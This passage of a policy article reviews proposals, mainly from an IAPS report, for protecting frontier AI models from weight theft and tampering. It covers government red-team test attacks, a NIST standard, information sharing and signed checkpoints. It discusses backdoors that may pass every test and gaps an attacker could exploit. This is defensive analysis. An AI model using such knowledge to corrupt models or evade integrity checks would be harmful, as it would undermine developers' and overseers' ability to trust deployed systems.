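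Developers have also published designs that they may not yet use. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic described how a confidential computing service could run a finished model. Irregular explains that attestation would let the user and the model's owner confirm which code was handling their data. The design is for inference and doesn't cover training.

Some useful protections were built for other purposes. Meta's engineers made training repeatable to find faulty servers, and the same method could help expose altered code on a single machine. Companies may also do more than they publish, since a detailed account of their checks would help an attacker avoid them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer signs its checkpoints if it has published nothing about it.

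### What IAPS wants governments to do

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure will produce enough protection, and they make four recommendations to the US government.

The first is a programme of test attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's infrastructure, while specialist companies would assume they already had access and try to corrupt a model. The work would be split because few teams have both skills. The attacks on models would use separate test clusters because a mistake in a real run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether such tests would be realistic enough. Splitting the work could also miss attacks that need both skills, such as using a stolen password to replace a checkpoint unnoticed.

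The programme would begin with one or two volunteers. By the third year it could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts, which would give it more force than any of the four documents from 2026.

The second recommendation is a voluntary NIST standard that covers theft and tampering together. It would start with protection at SL3 and add SL4 and SL5 as the technology matures. Deployed models would need regular checks against a signed hash, and developers would have to track their data and model versions.

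The third is a centre where AI companies, data-centre operators and security agencies could share information about attacks. The government's AI Action Plan already proposed such a centre, but for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include the companies that build the models. They also want legal protection for sharing details of attacks such as data poisoning, because competition law may not clearly allow such sharing.

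Finally, they ask government research agencies to recruit three programme managers. One would fund ways to detect subverted models, another would work on secure infrastructure, and the third would develop methods for safely using AI models that may be compromised.

### Which should come first?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry both pay too little attention to integrity. The documents partly support this claim. RAND's security levels initially focused on the theft of model weights, and RAND (2026) has since extended the framework to the algorithms behind the models. The SL5 draft lists integrity as a goal, but its rules for buildings depend on whether a company is concerned only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and other threats.

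Putting theft first is defensible because a developer can't recover a secret once a rival has copied it, but it can retrain an altered model or return to an earlier checkpoint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) stresses the value of the weights, algorithms and training data concentrated in these data centres, all of which a thief could use immediately. Banerjee and Aarne themselves thought states were unlikely to sabotage AI models at the capability levels of the time, but expected this to change as AI became central to weapons.

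The weakness of the theft-first argument is that a developer can repair an altered model only after discovering the change. A well-made backdoor may pass every test, and by the time anyone finds it, the model may have written code for thousands of companies or helped train its successor.

In practice, many defences serve both goals, so the order matters mainly for those that serve only one.

| Measure | Helps against theft | Helps against tampering |
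|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Yes | No |
| Staff vetting and two-person approval | Yes | Yes |
| Signed code and attested start-up | Yes | Yes |
| Signed checkpoints | No | Yes |
| Replay of training steps | No | Yes |

The other objection is that security slows research. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this discourages companies from adopting them. The SL5 draft could slow work substantially because it bans interactive coding in the zones that hold the weights. An engineer investigating a fault there couldn't simply open a session and try things, and every program would have to be tested and signed before it ran. Researchers could still run unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

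The draft also forbids direct network links between weight zones in different facilities and would require large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible and ask for evidence that could justify changing it. As a speculative example, they suggest that distributed reinforcement learning might exchange gradients once a day, whereas a run with a step every 20 seconds normally combines them 4,320 times a day.

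The cost objection is weaker against measures that deal only with tampering. Hashing checkpoints takes well under 1% of a run's time, while making the run exactly repeatable and replaying a sample of intervals might each add several percent to its cost. These measures mostly use machine time. Two-person review and locked-down code take up researchers' time, but a company that wants serious protection against theft by insiders needs much of that anyway.

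The SL5 Task Force's compromise is to prepare now and switch on full protection later. This works better against theft than against tampering. A company can start guarding a model when it becomes worth stealing, provided nobody has already taken it. Protection against tampering has to be in place before training begins, because a later check can only compare the weights with whatever records were kept. A developer that took six months to activate SL5 would bring its existing weights, code and data into the protected zone. Without signed records from the earlier period, it would have no good way to tell whether someone had already changed them.
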